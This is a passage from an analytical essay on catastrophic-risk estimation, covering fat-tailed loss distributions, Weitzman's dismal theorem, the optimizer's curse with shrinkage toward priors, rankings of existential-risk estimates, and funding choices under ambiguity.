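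Corral's stronger objection is that a lognormal distribution fits at least as well. It describes all 72 epidemics, while a Pareto law fits only the 43 that killed more than about 33,000 people. The Pareto exponent for those 43 is 0.34, not 0.62, so the estimate depends heavily on where the tail is assumed to start. When Corral simulated data from the lognormal, the graphs that Cirillo and Taleb had used as evidence looked the same as they did for the real epidemics.

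A lognormal always has a finite mean, but with Corral's fitted values that mean is about 26 million deaths per epidemic, more than five times the average in the record. Over half of it comes from epidemics that would kill more people than exist. The lognormal therefore needs a cap on deaths too, so choosing between the two curves doesn't by itself produce a reliable average.

Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, then turned to the transformation, which he calls "ad hoc and unphysical". It takes all the probability that the Pareto law puts above the world's population and piles it up just below that number. In effect, about 1 in 700 epidemics above the threshold would kill nearly everyone, and there is no medical reason to expect this. Corral kept the exponent at 0.62 and compared other ways of ending the tail:

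| How the tail ends | Mean deaths per epidemic above 200,000 |
|---|---|
| Cirillo and Taleb's transformation | 26.5 million |
| Other transformations of the same kind | 3.9–20.7 million |
| Pareto law cut off at 8 billion | 18.3 million |
| Gradual exponential decline | 2.7–21.4 million |
| Average of the record | 14.0 million |

The first figure is higher than Cirillo and Taleb's own 20.1 million, probably because Corral used a simpler Pareto curve. Most of these curves nearly coincide up to about a billion deaths, and the chance that 72 epidemics would include one that large is about 1%. The record therefore can't show which curve is right above that level. Corral concludes that calculating the mean is pointless. That seems right for any single figure, but his comparison is useful because it shows how much the mean depends on the choice of curve.

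### How much the cap matters

The simplest way to make an infinite mean finite is to cut the Pareto law off at a maximum loss h. The mean is then

mean = αm/(1 − α) × [(h/m)^(1−α) − 1] / [1 − (m/h)^α]

The table gives this mean as a multiple of the minimum loss.

| Cap, as a multiple of the minimum loss | α = 2 | α = 1.1 | α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 6.6 | 35 |
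| 100,000 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 71 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 8.2 | 145 |
| No cap | 2 | 11 | Infinite |

An analyst can ignore the cap on losses when the tail exponent α is 2, but when α is 0.7, raising the cap tenfold roughly doubles the mean, however high the cap already is. Two analysts who agree on every recorded event could therefore produce estimates of mean loss that differ fourfold because one caps losses at $1 trillion and the other at $100 trillion. Similarly, expected deaths rose to about 2.5 times the earlier estimate when Glennerster and colleagues raised their cap on epidemics to human extinction.

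### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists had a similar debate about climate change, but over lost welfare instead of deaths. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved a result he called the dismal theorem.

An extra dollar is worth more to people who have become poor. Economists often write its value as C^(−η), where C is consumption as a fraction of today's and η measures aversion to risk. If η = 2, a dollar is worth 100 times as much as now to people whose consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much if it falls to a hundredth. The value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

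The second is uncertainty about the size of the uncertainty. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve of unknown width. An analyst can estimate the width from past data, but has to allow for the chance that it is much larger than the estimate. Averaging over all the possible widths gives a Student-t distribution, whose tails shrink like a Pareto law's, far more slowly than a bell curve's.

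As a fall in log consumption gets larger, its probability shrinks only as a power of its size, while the value of an extra dollar grows exponentially. Their product grows without limit, so the expected value of one guaranteed future dollar is infinite. More data make the tail thinner, but the expected value remains infinite with any finite amount of data. Taken literally, the result means society should give up almost all its income to avoid the risk.

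Weitzman doesn't take the infinite result literally. He sets a floor under consumption, below which civilization in effect dies, and ties it to what people would pay to reduce the chance of that happening. With η = 2, the floor is 1% of today's consumption if people value survival at 100 times consumption per person, and 0.1% if they value it at 1,000 times. Under the theorem, the expected value of the guaranteed dollar rises without limit as people value survival more. In his view, replacing infinity with a finite number doesn't solve the problem, because that number depends on how much people value survival, which nobody knows.

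### Nordhaus's reply and the limits on losses

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, replied that the theorem depends on strong assumptions. He first objected to the assumption that the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. This assumption implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10²⁰. In practice, societies accept tiny risks of extinction when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

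The theorem also applies only if the tail is fat enough, given how averse people are to risk. Nordhaus estimated tail exponents from about 2.3 to 4.5, using ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and a second dataset on consumption. Taking 3 as typical, he calculated that η would have to be at least 4 for the theorem to apply, which is more than economists usually assume.

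That threshold seems to be one too high. If the chance that consumption falls below 1/x of its normal level is proportional to x^(−a), the expected value of an extra dollar is infinite whenever η is at least a, not a + 1. The theorem still fails at η = 2, but at η = 3, which many economists consider reasonable, it would hold for the lowest of his exponents. Falls in national output are also an imperfect guide to a worldwide collapse, because a country in crisis can still trade with others and receive aid.

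The two economists also disagreed about how to combine evidence, for the same reasons forecasters do. Weitzman had taken 22 studies of how much the climate warms when carbon dioxide doubles and averaged their upper 5% points (the warming with a 5% chance of being exceeded), which gave 7°C. Nordhaus objected that combining studies with independent data should narrow the range. In his example, averaging the upper limits from a sample of 10 observations and a sample of 10,000 gives a limit 18 times higher than combining the data does. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), which answered an earlier version of these objections, Weitzman replied that most of the studies are rival models, not repeated samples from one model. If so, averaging whole distributions is reasonable, but averaging their 5% points is still only an approximation.

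Weitzman also replied that his argument doesn't depend on the exact mathematics. Even if physics limited warming, the welfare loss at that limit would be huge and unknown. Nordhaus had used the same formula for the value of a dollar in his own models, so rejecting it for extreme cases cast doubt on his own results.

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, examines what happens when the value of an extra dollar has a ceiling. He compares a Pareto distribution of warming with α = 4/3 to a distribution with a thin exponential tail. Both give about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. He assumes that T degrees of warming cuts consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level, which is very harsh because 10°C would destroy 91% of consumption. With η = 2 and no ceiling, the expected value of an extra dollar is 13 times today's under the thin tail and infinite under the Pareto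 distribution.

If the value of a dollar stops rising at 20°C, the figures are 13 for the thin-tailed distribution and 21 for the Pareto distribution. If it stops at 10°C, both are about 13, and if it stops at 8°C, the thin-tailed figure is higher, at 12 versus 11. When the ceiling is low, moderately bad outcomes matter more than extreme ones, and the thin-tailed distribution makes some moderately bad outcomes more likely than the Pareto does. Pindyck concludes that a fat tail doesn't by itself justify spending more.

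Pindyck is right that real willingness to pay has a limit, since nobody can pay more than they have, but Weitzman is right that we can know a limit exists without knowing where it is. Pandemic deaths cannot exceed the world's population, yet Corral's means range from 2.7 million to 26.5 million. For lost welfare, the limit is in dispute. The published version of Nordhaus's critique, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), finds no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

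### When sharing a risk makes it worse

Insurance works because the average of many independent losses is more predictable than any one loss. If 100 insurers each hold one independent risk, they can all reduce their uncertainty by trading until each holds a hundredth of every risk. This can fail when the losses have an infinite mean.

Suppose ten insurers each face one independent Pareto loss with tail index α and agree to split the total equally. An insurer's share exceeds some large amount x mainly when one of the ten losses exceeds 10x. At α = 2, a loss above 10x is 100 times rarer than a loss above x, but any of the ten losses could be that large, so sharing cuts an insurer's probability of losing more than x to a tenth. At α = 0.7, a loss above 10x is only five times rarer, so sharing doubles that probability.

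Chen and Wang review proofs that, for independent, identically distributed Pareto losses with α of 1 or less, a shared loss is more likely than an unshared one to exceed any given amount above the minimum. Anyone who prefers smaller losses should therefore keep a single risk. In the market models they describe, insurers holding such risks may swap whole positions but never share them. The opposite holds for gains, so an investor in technologies whose profits have an infinite mean should spread money as widely as possible.

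Insurance policies have payout limits, which make the mean finite. In one of the models, insurers then want to share risks again. In another, by Ibragimov and colleagues, sharing a few risks does harm but sharing many helps, so insurers can get stuck holding single risks even though a large enough pool would help them all. A government that sets up a catastrophe pool should therefore check that payouts have a limit and that the pool is big enough. Losses above the limit fall on the victims or on the government.

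### Reporting a loss without a reliable mean

An analyst can safely report a mean if it barely changes when the cap on losses moves tenfold. This is usually true when the tail exponent is 2 or more, or when a contract has a fixed payout limit. Between 1 and 2, the mean exists but needs a range, and the average of past losses is a poor estimate of it. At 1 or below, the mean is only as reliable as the reason for the cap. "Expected deaths, counting no epidemic worse than 1918" is a meaningful figure as long as the condition is always stated with it.

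When the cap is uncertain, the exceedance curve is better to report than the mean because most of the curve doesn't depend on the cap. For Pareto-distributed losses of at least $10 million with α = 0.7, raising the cap from $100 billion to $10 trillion increases the mean loss per event from about $350 million to $1.45 billion. The loss that 1 event in 100 exceeds rises only from $5.8 billion to $7.1 billion. The curve should extend past the largest recorded event, with that part marked as extrapolation.

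In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019), Taleb argues that a "disaster" has no typical size under a fat tail, so the probability of one is a poor guide to the size of the loss. The panel of 272 AI experts had this problem with its top category, which ranged from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion.

The share of the mean that comes from the worst 1% of outcomes is also worth reporting. In the $10 million example it is 61% with the lowest cap and 90% with the highest, so the mean depends mostly on events outside readers' experience. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributes around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to the tail.

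Finally, an analyst should give the mean loss under several caps and ask whether the proposed measure would prevent the events whose losses fall between one cap and the next. Nordhaus points out that if no policy could stop the worst asteroids, they have no bearing on which policy to choose, however much they add to the expected loss. A vaccine stockpile might likewise do little against an epidemic that kills billions. The stockpile's value could then stay about the same as the cap rises, even though the expected loss grows.

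## Why the top-ranked risk is probably overestimated

When an analyst ranks risks by estimated loss, the estimate for the top-ranked risk is probably too high, even if the analyst is careful and has no tendency to exaggerate. Every estimate contains some error, and a risk is more likely to rank first if its error pushed the estimate up.

### How unbiased estimates produce a biased winner

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this problem its name. In its simplest example, a decision maker compares three options whose true value is zero. Each estimate has a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1, so no single estimate is biased. But the decision maker picks the option with the highest estimate, and that estimate averages 0.85 even though the option's true value is zero.

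The average overestimate grows with the number of options, from 0.56 standard deviations with two to 1.03 with four, 1.54 with ten and about 2 with thirty.

Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) gives a short proof that works for any unbiased errors. The top-ranked option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, and its true value is no higher than the best option's. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error. The best option's error averages zero, so the top-ranked option's error averages zero or more.

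The overestimate shrinks as the options' true values get further apart. If the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the winner by 0.54 on average. If they are three standard deviations apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07. Smith and Winkler (2007) published these overestimates to correct a simulation error in their original paper, which had given 0.22 instead of 0.54 and so made the overestimate seem to shrink faster than it does.

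Picking the highest estimate adds less bias when the estimates share errors. Suppose two risks have the same expected loss, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that the top estimate is too high. If the errors always match, the chance is 50%, and picking the top estimate adds no bias. Selection should therefore add less bias when one team produces ten estimates with one method than when ten teams produce one each.

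Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse makes the estimate over-optimistic but doesn't make the choice a bad one. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the top-ranked option is still the best bet. An official can then ignore the curse when choosing which risk to examine first, but not when deciding how much to spend.

### Why the least understood risks rise to the top

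When some estimates are less reliable than others, picking the highest one can lead to the wrong choice. A reader of the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* invented a game with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box is labeled 50 coins, which is almost exact. The other nine boxes hold 45 coins each, but their labels include random errors of up to 20 coins. Five of those labels came out above 50, and the highest was 60. Anyone who picked the box labeled 60 would have got fewer coins than the first box holds.

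Errors in loss estimates can be large enough to make the top-ranked risk look far worse than it is. Suppose ten risks have the same true expected loss, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of two. The highest estimate will typically be about three times too high. If the standard deviation is two orders of magnitude, it will typically be about 1,200 times too high. In a list that mixes estimates with small and large errors, a poorly understood risk will usually come first. Another will usually come last, since errors push estimates down as often as up, but the bottom of a ranking gets little attention.

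### Moving the estimate toward a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what the analyst would expect before seeing the estimate. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, illustrates this in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) with a beer-rating website that adds ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average score of 3.66 out of 5. A beer with one five-star review gets 3.78, while a beer with a hundred gets 4.88.

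This correction is shrinkage. For losses that vary by orders of magnitude, the analyst can apply it to base-10 logarithms:

posterior = prior + (estimate − prior) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the spread of true values around the prior, and σ is the typical error of the estimate, both in orders of magnitude. The fraction at the end is the weight to give the estimate.

Suppose risks of a certain kind typically cost $1 billion a year, with a spread of one order of magnitude. Someone estimates that a new one costs $1 trillion a year, with an error of two orders of magnitude. In billions, the base-10 logarithms are 0 for the prior and 3 for the estimate. The weight on the estimate is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, so the posterior logarithm is 0.6. The corrected median is therefore about $4 billion, 250 times lower than the estimate.

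The expected loss is higher than the corrected median because some uncertainty remains. The remaining variance is τ²σ²/(τ² + σ²), or 0.8. A lognormal distribution that wide has a mean about eight times its median, so the expected loss is about $33 billion a year. The chance that the true figure is $1 trillion or more is only about 0.4%, but those cases account for about a quarter of the mean. A ranking by expected loss should use the mean, because the median doesn't reflect how bad the worst cases are.

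The choice can reverse a ranking. The table applies the same prior to a well-studied risk and to the poorly understood one:

| | Well-studied risk | Poorly understood risk |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate, per year | $30 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Error, in orders of magnitude | 0.3 | 2 |
| Weight on the estimate | 92% | 20% |
| Corrected median | $23 billion | $4 billion |
| Corrected mean | $28 billion | $33 billion |

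In the raw estimates, the poorly understood risk has 33 times the expected loss of the well-studied one. After the correction, the means are nearly equal, and the well-studied risk has a much higher median.

The median and mean of the corrected estimate are easy to confuse. In the philosophical dialogue *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) considers someone who estimates a probability at 1 in 10¹², with an error of three orders of magnitude. The prior is 1 in 10¹⁶, with a spread of two orders. Russell concludes that the person should cut the estimate by a factor of 225. The formula for combining the prior with the estimate gives a median about 1/590 of the estimate, but a mean about 2.6 times the estimate. Since Russell's character is deciding by expected value, the mean is the right figure, and on these numbers the correction should raise the estimate.

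### titotal's model of existential risk rankings

The blog post *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) applies the curse to rankings of threats that could wipe out humanity. It simulates a researcher who estimates the danger of 100 threats and picks the highest. The true probabilities start at 1 in 10 million and follow a power law, so threats ten times as dangerous are ten times rarer. Each estimate has a lognormal error with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and the simulation caps estimates at 100%.

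After several thousand runs, the top-ranked threat typically looked at least 50,000 times as likely to cause extinction as it really was. The superforecasters' forecast of extinction from AI implies an expected loss of about $510 billion a year, and dividing that by 50,000 would reduce it to about $10 million a year.

Most of this factor can be worked out by hand. The largest of 100 errors from a bell curve averages 2.5 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the largest error averages five orders, or a factor of 100,000. The true threat levels in the simulation vary much less than the errors, so the top-ranked threat usually has one of the largest errors. With ten threats, the same calculation gives a factor of about 1,200, close to the 1,000 that titotal found.

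titotal also mixed 50 well-understood threats, with errors of one order of magnitude, and 50 speculative ones, with errors of two. In the typical run, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one, but was really only a quarter as dangerous.

One reader, dan.pandori, argued that the model's parameters explain the result, because the true threats vary only about a hundredfold while the errors cover eight orders of magnitude. When titotal reran the model with more varied threats and errors of 1.5 orders of magnitude, the typical overestimate fell to a little over 100-fold, which is still large but about 500 times smaller than the headline figure.

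The size of the error is the most important assumption, and the evidence for it is indirect. titotal inferred it from the spread of experts' answers. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, another of titotal's essays, cites a survey about AI in which answers ran from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. But a ranking usually relies on a group's median or average, which should be more reliable than one person's answer if people's errors are partly independent. titotal replied that the people who study these risks know and influence one another, so they probably share many errors. Some of the error does seem to be shared, but the spread of answers can't show how much.

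Another reader, Jack_S, objected that the model leaves out highly dangerous threats by assumption. Under titotal's power law, there is only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that any of the 100 threats has a true probability of 1% or more, so an estimate of 5% is almost certainly too high before anyone looks at the evidence for it. Jack_S added that many people came to worry about AI through arguments rather than by ranking a list of threats, and that evidence has accumulated since. titotal replied that people ask about AI rather than supervolcanoes because somebody had already ranked it high. This is a fair point about why AI gets attention, but it doesn't show that later evidence failed to correct the original error.

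titotal accepts that nobody can check the model against real extinction probabilities, and that the true factor could be orders of magnitude higher or lower. The argument gives a good reason to expect some overestimate at the top of such a ranking, but its size depends almost entirely on how large the errors are.

### Where the prior comes from

A beer website can calculate its average score, but GiveWell points out that a charity that treats intestinal worms could be compared with similar charities, all health charities or charities in general, and nobody knows the average for any of these groups. Even the website had no formal reason to add ten imaginary reviews instead of one or a hundred, and its rankings seem to have changed dramatically when it reduced the number.

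The problem is worse for catastrophes. Jim Buhler, commenting on titotal's article, noted that a new health programme probably resembles the many that researchers have already tested, but there is no reason to expect work on extinction risks to be about as effective as health programmes. The next table shows how much the prior affects the $1 trillion estimate with an error of two orders of magnitude.

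| Prior median | Spread of the prior, in orders of magnitude | Corrected median | Corrected mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.5 | $1.5 billion | $2.8 billion |
| $0.1 billion | 1 | $0.6 billion | $5.3 billion |
| $1 billion | 1 | $4 billion | $33 billion |
| $10 billion | 1 | $25 billion | $210 billion |
| $1 billion | 2 | $32 billion | $6,300 billion |

The corrected means differ by a factor of more than 2,000. In the last row, the correction raises the estimate to six times its original value. More than three-quarters of the corrected mean in that row comes from cases where the expected loss exceeds $100 trillion a year, about equal to world output, so an analyst with a wide prior also needs to cap the expected loss.

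With a spread of one order of magnitude, raising the prior tenfold multiplies the corrected loss by 6.3, while raising the estimate tenfold multiplies it by only 1.6. Two analysts who disagree about a poorly understood risk should therefore argue about the prior first.

One partial solution is to estimate the prior from the estimates themselves. Gelman and two colleagues proposed a version of this, called hierarchical Bayes, in 2007. The variance of a set of estimates should roughly equal the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors, so an analyst who knows the error variance can subtract it to estimate the variance of the true values.

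Lloyd's expected losses are $396 billion for a pandemic, $140 billion for a cyberattack and $17 billion for a solar storm. Their base-10 logarithms have a variance of about 0.49. If each estimate had an independent error of one order of magnitude, the errors would have a variance of 1, more than enough to explain the differences. The analyst would then treat the three risks as equally costly, at about $98 billion each. With errors of half an order of magnitude, which may be more realistic because the three estimates share a method, the corrected medians are about $193 billion, $116 billion and $42 billion. The ranking stays the same, but the largest loss falls from 23 times the smallest to less than five times.

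Three estimates are too few to measure a spread reliably. Published estimates are also a biased sample of risks, since people rarely publish a figure for a risk that nobody fears. A prior based on them is probably too high for a newly imagined threat, while titotal's prior may be too low for threats that still look serious after years of scrutiny.

### Lopsided errors and hidden catastrophes

The formula assumes that a tenfold overestimate is as likely as a tenfold underestimate. This is reasonable when an analyst multiplies many uncertain factors whose errors are independent. The estimates are still biased in ordinary units, though, because the mean of a lognormal distribution is higher than its median.

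Real errors may also be biased in one direction. For example, an estimate may be too low if it leaves out deaths, or too high if it comes from a company that sells protection. An analyst who knows the direction and rough size of a bias should remove it before applying the formula. In the worked example, removing a tenfold exaggeration lowers the result by only a factor of 1.6, because the estimate already had little weight.

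Shrinkage can hide a real catastrophe. If the new risk does cost $1 trillion a year, as estimated, the corrected mean is 30 times too low and the corrected median 250 times too low. Under the assumed prior, only about 1 risk in 740 is that costly, so the correction is right far more often than it is wrong, but the few cases where it is wrong matter most.

The size of the discount depends on the tail of the prior. Under a lognormal prior, the discount keeps growing as the estimate gets larger. If true expected losses instead follow a Pareto law with a tail exponent of 0.7, and the estimate's error is one order of magnitude, the corrected mean is about a third of the estimate. This fraction is the same for estimates of $1 trillion and $100 trillion, as long as the estimate is well above the minimum loss and below any cap. Nobody knows whether expected losses from different risks follow such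 a law, because the exponents near 0.7 in the previous section describe the sizes of events within a single hazard.

GiveWell's example is harsher because it uses ordinary units and assumes that the error is as large as the claim. With a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of X shrinks to X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 becomes about 0.1 and a claim of 100 about 0.01, so the larger the claimed disaster, the less it counts. GiveWell had in mind a stranger who threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people unless someone hands over a few dollars, and dismissing that threat is sensible. Applying this rule to a physicist's calculation about an asteroid would be a mistake, because the calculation's error doesn't grow in proportion to the asteroid's size.

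Shrinkage also raises low estimates. With the original prior, an estimate of $1 million a year gives a posterior median of about $250 million and a mean of about $2.1 billion. Officials who apply the correction only to high estimates will underestimate the total.

### The case against relying on the correction

Ben-Haim objects that the correction requires probability distributions the analyst doesn't have. He prefers to ask how wrong the estimates could be before an option fails to give an acceptable result. The correction is also sure to remove the bias only if the prior matches the distribution of true values, which nobody can check for extinction or a trillion-dollar cyberattack.

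Some critics would not use these estimates at all. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of extinction from AI are far too unreliable to be useful. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* objects even to a well-chosen adjustment of an estimate, because an analyst who then maximizes expected value treats a poorly supported 50% estimate the same as a well-supported one.

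Priors are hard to justify, but leaving one out doesn't avoid the problem. Taking a $1 trillion estimate at face value amounts to using a prior with an unlimited spread, on which a yearly loss of $1 quadrillion is as plausible as one of $1 billion, and hardly anyone believes that. GiveWell similarly argues that the difficulty of justifying a prior is no reason to omit it. Ranking risks by impression doesn't remove the curse either, because impressions also contain errors, and officials have probably overestimated the danger of the risk that frightens them most.

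GiveWell's point about the shaky 50% matters most when there is time to learn more. For a single decision that can't wait, the two probabilities imply the same expected loss. But more research could change the shaky one a lot, so it is worth spending more to investigate it. In the worked example, if a new study cut the error from two orders of magnitude to one and the estimate stayed at $1 trillion, the corrected mean would rise from $33 billion to about $119 billion.

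## Choosing what to fund while the estimates disagree

Funders pay for measures, and the largest risk may have no good measure against it. If a risk costs $1,000 billion a year but the best programme would prevent only a ten-thousandth of the loss, the programme saves $0.1 billion. A programme that prevents a tenth of a $20 billion risk saves $2 billion. Funders should therefore rank measures by net benefit:

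net benefit = expected loss × share the measure prevents − cost of the measure

The formula still includes expected loss, so when estimates of that loss differ, the results will also differ. But the difference matters only if it changes which measure ranks first.

### One agreed risk and one disputed risk

Suppose everyone agrees that risk X causes $20 billion in losses a year. Some analysts think risk Y causes $1 billion a year and others think $1,000 billion. For each risk, a measure costing $1 billion a year would cut the loss by a tenth, but the budget covers only one measure. The total loss in the table is the combined loss from both risks after the measure, plus the $1 billion spent.

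| | Y costs $1 billion | Y costs $1,000 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit of funding X | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Net benefit of funding Y | −$0.9 billion | $99 billion |
| Total loss after funding X | $20 billion | $1,019 billion |
| Total loss after funding Y | $21.9 billion | $921 billion |

A funder could apply any of four simple rules:

| Rule | Funding X | Funding Y | Better choice |
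|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected net benefit, with equal weights | $1 billion | $49 billion | Y |
| Smallest worst-case total loss | $1,019 billion | $921 billion | Y |
| Smallest worst-case regret | $98 billion | $1.9 billion | Y |
| Best guaranteed net benefit | $1 billion | −$0.9 billion | X |

Regret is the gap between the result of a choice and the best result available. A funder who picks Y has a regret of $1.9 billion if the low estimate of Y's losses is right, while one who picks X has a regret of $98 billion if the high estimate is right.

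The second and fourth rules are both based on the worst case, but they favour different measures. The second minimises the worst total loss, which occurs when the high estimate is right, and Y's measure helps most then. The fourth maximises the worst net benefit, which occurs when the low estimate is right, because most of the money spent on Y is then wasted. Officials will tend to prefer the second rule if they are more worried about a disaster than about being blamed for wasted money.

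### How much weight the high estimate needs

Equal weights are hard to defend. Sunstein (2024) argues in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that treating every possibility as equally likely is essentially arbitrary when nobody knows the probabilities. In this example, though, the choice doesn't depend on the exact weights.

Because the two measures cost the same and prevent the same share, Y is the better choice whenever its expected loss is above $20 billion. If the high estimate has a weight of p, the expected loss in billions is

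1 × (1 − p) + 1,000 × p = 1 + 999p

This exceeds 20 when p is above the break-even probability of 19/999, or about 1.9%. Two analysts who give the high estimate weights of 5% and 90% disagree widely about Y, but both weights are above 1.9%, so both analysts should fund the same measure.

The break-even probability depends on the other inputs:

| Change to the example | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
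| None | 1.9% |
| Y's measure costs $2 billion | 2.9% |
| Y's measure prevents 1% of the loss, not 10% | 20% |
| The high estimate is $100 billion | 19% |
| The high estimate is $10,000 billion | 0.19% |

Doubling a measure's cost hardly matters, but if the measure works a tenth as well, funders must give the higher risk estimate ten times the weight to justify funding it. They should therefore examine whether a measure works at least as carefully as they examine the size of the risk.

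The last row shows a weakness of the method. Anyone can lower the break-even probability by claiming a larger loss, so the weight on a claim should usually fall as the claim grows. Shrinkage does this. Using only two estimates can also mislead, because the true loss may lie between them. In the previous section's example, a loss of $1 trillion or more had only a 0.4% chance after shrinkage, but Y would still be the better choice at the corrected mean of $33 billion.

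### What it is worth to settle the dispute

Suppose a study could establish for certain which estimate of the expected loss from Y is right. The funder would then pick X if that loss is low and Y if it is high. The study is valuable only when it changes the choice the funder would have made without it.

At a 50% weight, the funder would pick Y without the study. The study has a 50% chance of showing that this is a mistake and saving $1.9 billion a year, so the study is worth 0.5 × $1.9 billion, or $0.95 billion a year. At a 2% weight, the funder would still pick Y but would be wrong 98% of the time, so the study is worth 0.98 × $1.9 billion, or $1.86 billion a year.

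| Weight on the high estimate | Choice without the study | Yearly value of settling the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | X | $0.10 billion |
| 1% | X | $0.98 billion |
| 2% | Y | $1.86 billion |
| 10% | Y | $1.71 billion |
| 50% | Y | $0.95 billion |
| 90% | Y | $0.19 billion |

Research is most valuable at the break-even probability, where the funder is least sure what to do. It is worth only half as much at 50%, where the dispute looks most serious.

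Real studies are sometimes wrong, which widens the difference between the two cases. Suppose a study gives the right answer 90% of the time. If the funder starts with a 2% weight on the high estimate, a "high" result raises that weight to about 16% and a "low" result cuts it to 0.2%. The funder therefore follows the study, which is worth about $1.5 billion a year. If the funder starts with a 50% weight, even a "low" result leaves 10% on the high estimate. The funder would pick Y whatever the study found, so the study is worth nothing for this decision.

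Funding also shouldn't wait for more research. Sunstein quotes earlier US government guidance that let agencies defer a decision until they had better data but warned that delay also has costs. At a 50% weight, a year without either measure would lose an expected $49 billion in net benefit, in exchange for information worth $0.95 billion a year. The funder should pay for Y now and switch if the evidence changes.

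### Judging by the worst plausible probability

The expected-value rule needs a weight, and some theorists think a reasonable person may not have one. The classic evidence is a 1961 thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones, and urn B holds 100 black and red balls in an unknown mix. A bet pays $100 for correctly naming the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. People typically don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on urn A.

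No single probability of drawing black from urn B explains these preferences. Someone who thinks that probability is below 50% should prefer betting on red from urn B to making any bet on urn A. Economists call uncertainty about the probabilities themselves ambiguity, and most people in this experiment avoid it.

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) suppose that people hold a set of probabilities and judge each option by its lowest expected value over the set. If the chance of black in urn B could be anything from 40% to 60%, this rule values a bet on either colour at $40, compared with $50 for urn A. They proved that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions behaves as if following this rule.

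Two of the conditions matter most. The first is that mixing each of two options with the same sure outcome in the same proportion never reverses their ranking. The second, uncertainty aversion, is that someone indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. In urn B, tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so the mixture removes the ambiguity.

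Suppose a funder accepts any weight from 1% to 50% on the high estimate of Y. If the funder minimizes the worst-case total loss, the 50% weight decides the choice. The expected total there is $519.5 billion after funding X and about $471 billion after funding Y, so the funder picks Y. If the funder instead maximizes the worst-case net benefit, the 1% weight decides it. Y yields a net benefit of $0.1 billion there and X yields $1 billion, so the funder picks X. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory ranks options by their final outcomes, which supports using total loss. Under that rule, Y wins if the funder accepts one adviser's 2% weight as plausible, even if every other adviser says zero.

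The main objection to the rule is that the most extreme probability in the set determines the choice, and the theory doesn't specify which probabilities an official should include. Gilboa and Schmeidler deduce the set from a person's choices, so their theorem is no reason to include every published estimate. The strongest argument for the rule is that it lets people who can't honestly name one probability choose consistently, and protects them from the most harmful error.

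*Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes two standards for a choice. A choice is objectively rational if it has the higher expected utility under every probability in the set, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected utility across the set is higher than the alternative's. With weights from 5% to 50%, funding Y is objectively rational, and only someone who disputes the range can object. With weights from 1% to 50%, neither measure is objectively rational, and the funder has to rely on an attitude to ambiguity.

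### Making ambiguity aversion a matter of degree

The worst-case rule ignores everything except the worst probability. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, keep all the candidate probabilities and penalize options that do badly under some of them. Their formula for the value of an option is

value = E_μ[ φ( E_π[u] ) ]

The inner part is the expected utility if one candidate model, π, is right. The function φ transforms each model's expected utility, and the outer part averages the transformed values using weights μ on the models. If φ is a straight line, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If φ curves so that low expected utilities count extra, the person is averse to ambiguity.

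Suppose the funder measures each outcome by the square of the total loss. Funding X gives 20² under the low estimate and 1,019² under the high one, and funding Y gives 21.9² and 921². Y has the lower weighted average once the high estimate has a weight of about 0.04%, compared with 1.9% when the funder averages the losses without squaring them. A steeper penalty on large losses would lower this threshold further and bring the choice closer to the worst-case rule.

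The best argument for this model is that it separates what people believe (μ) from how much they dislike uncertainty (φ). Two officials can then find out whether they disagree about the evidence for Y or about how cautious to be. The worst-case rule combines the two, since a wide set of probabilities could reflect either poor evidence or a cautious official.

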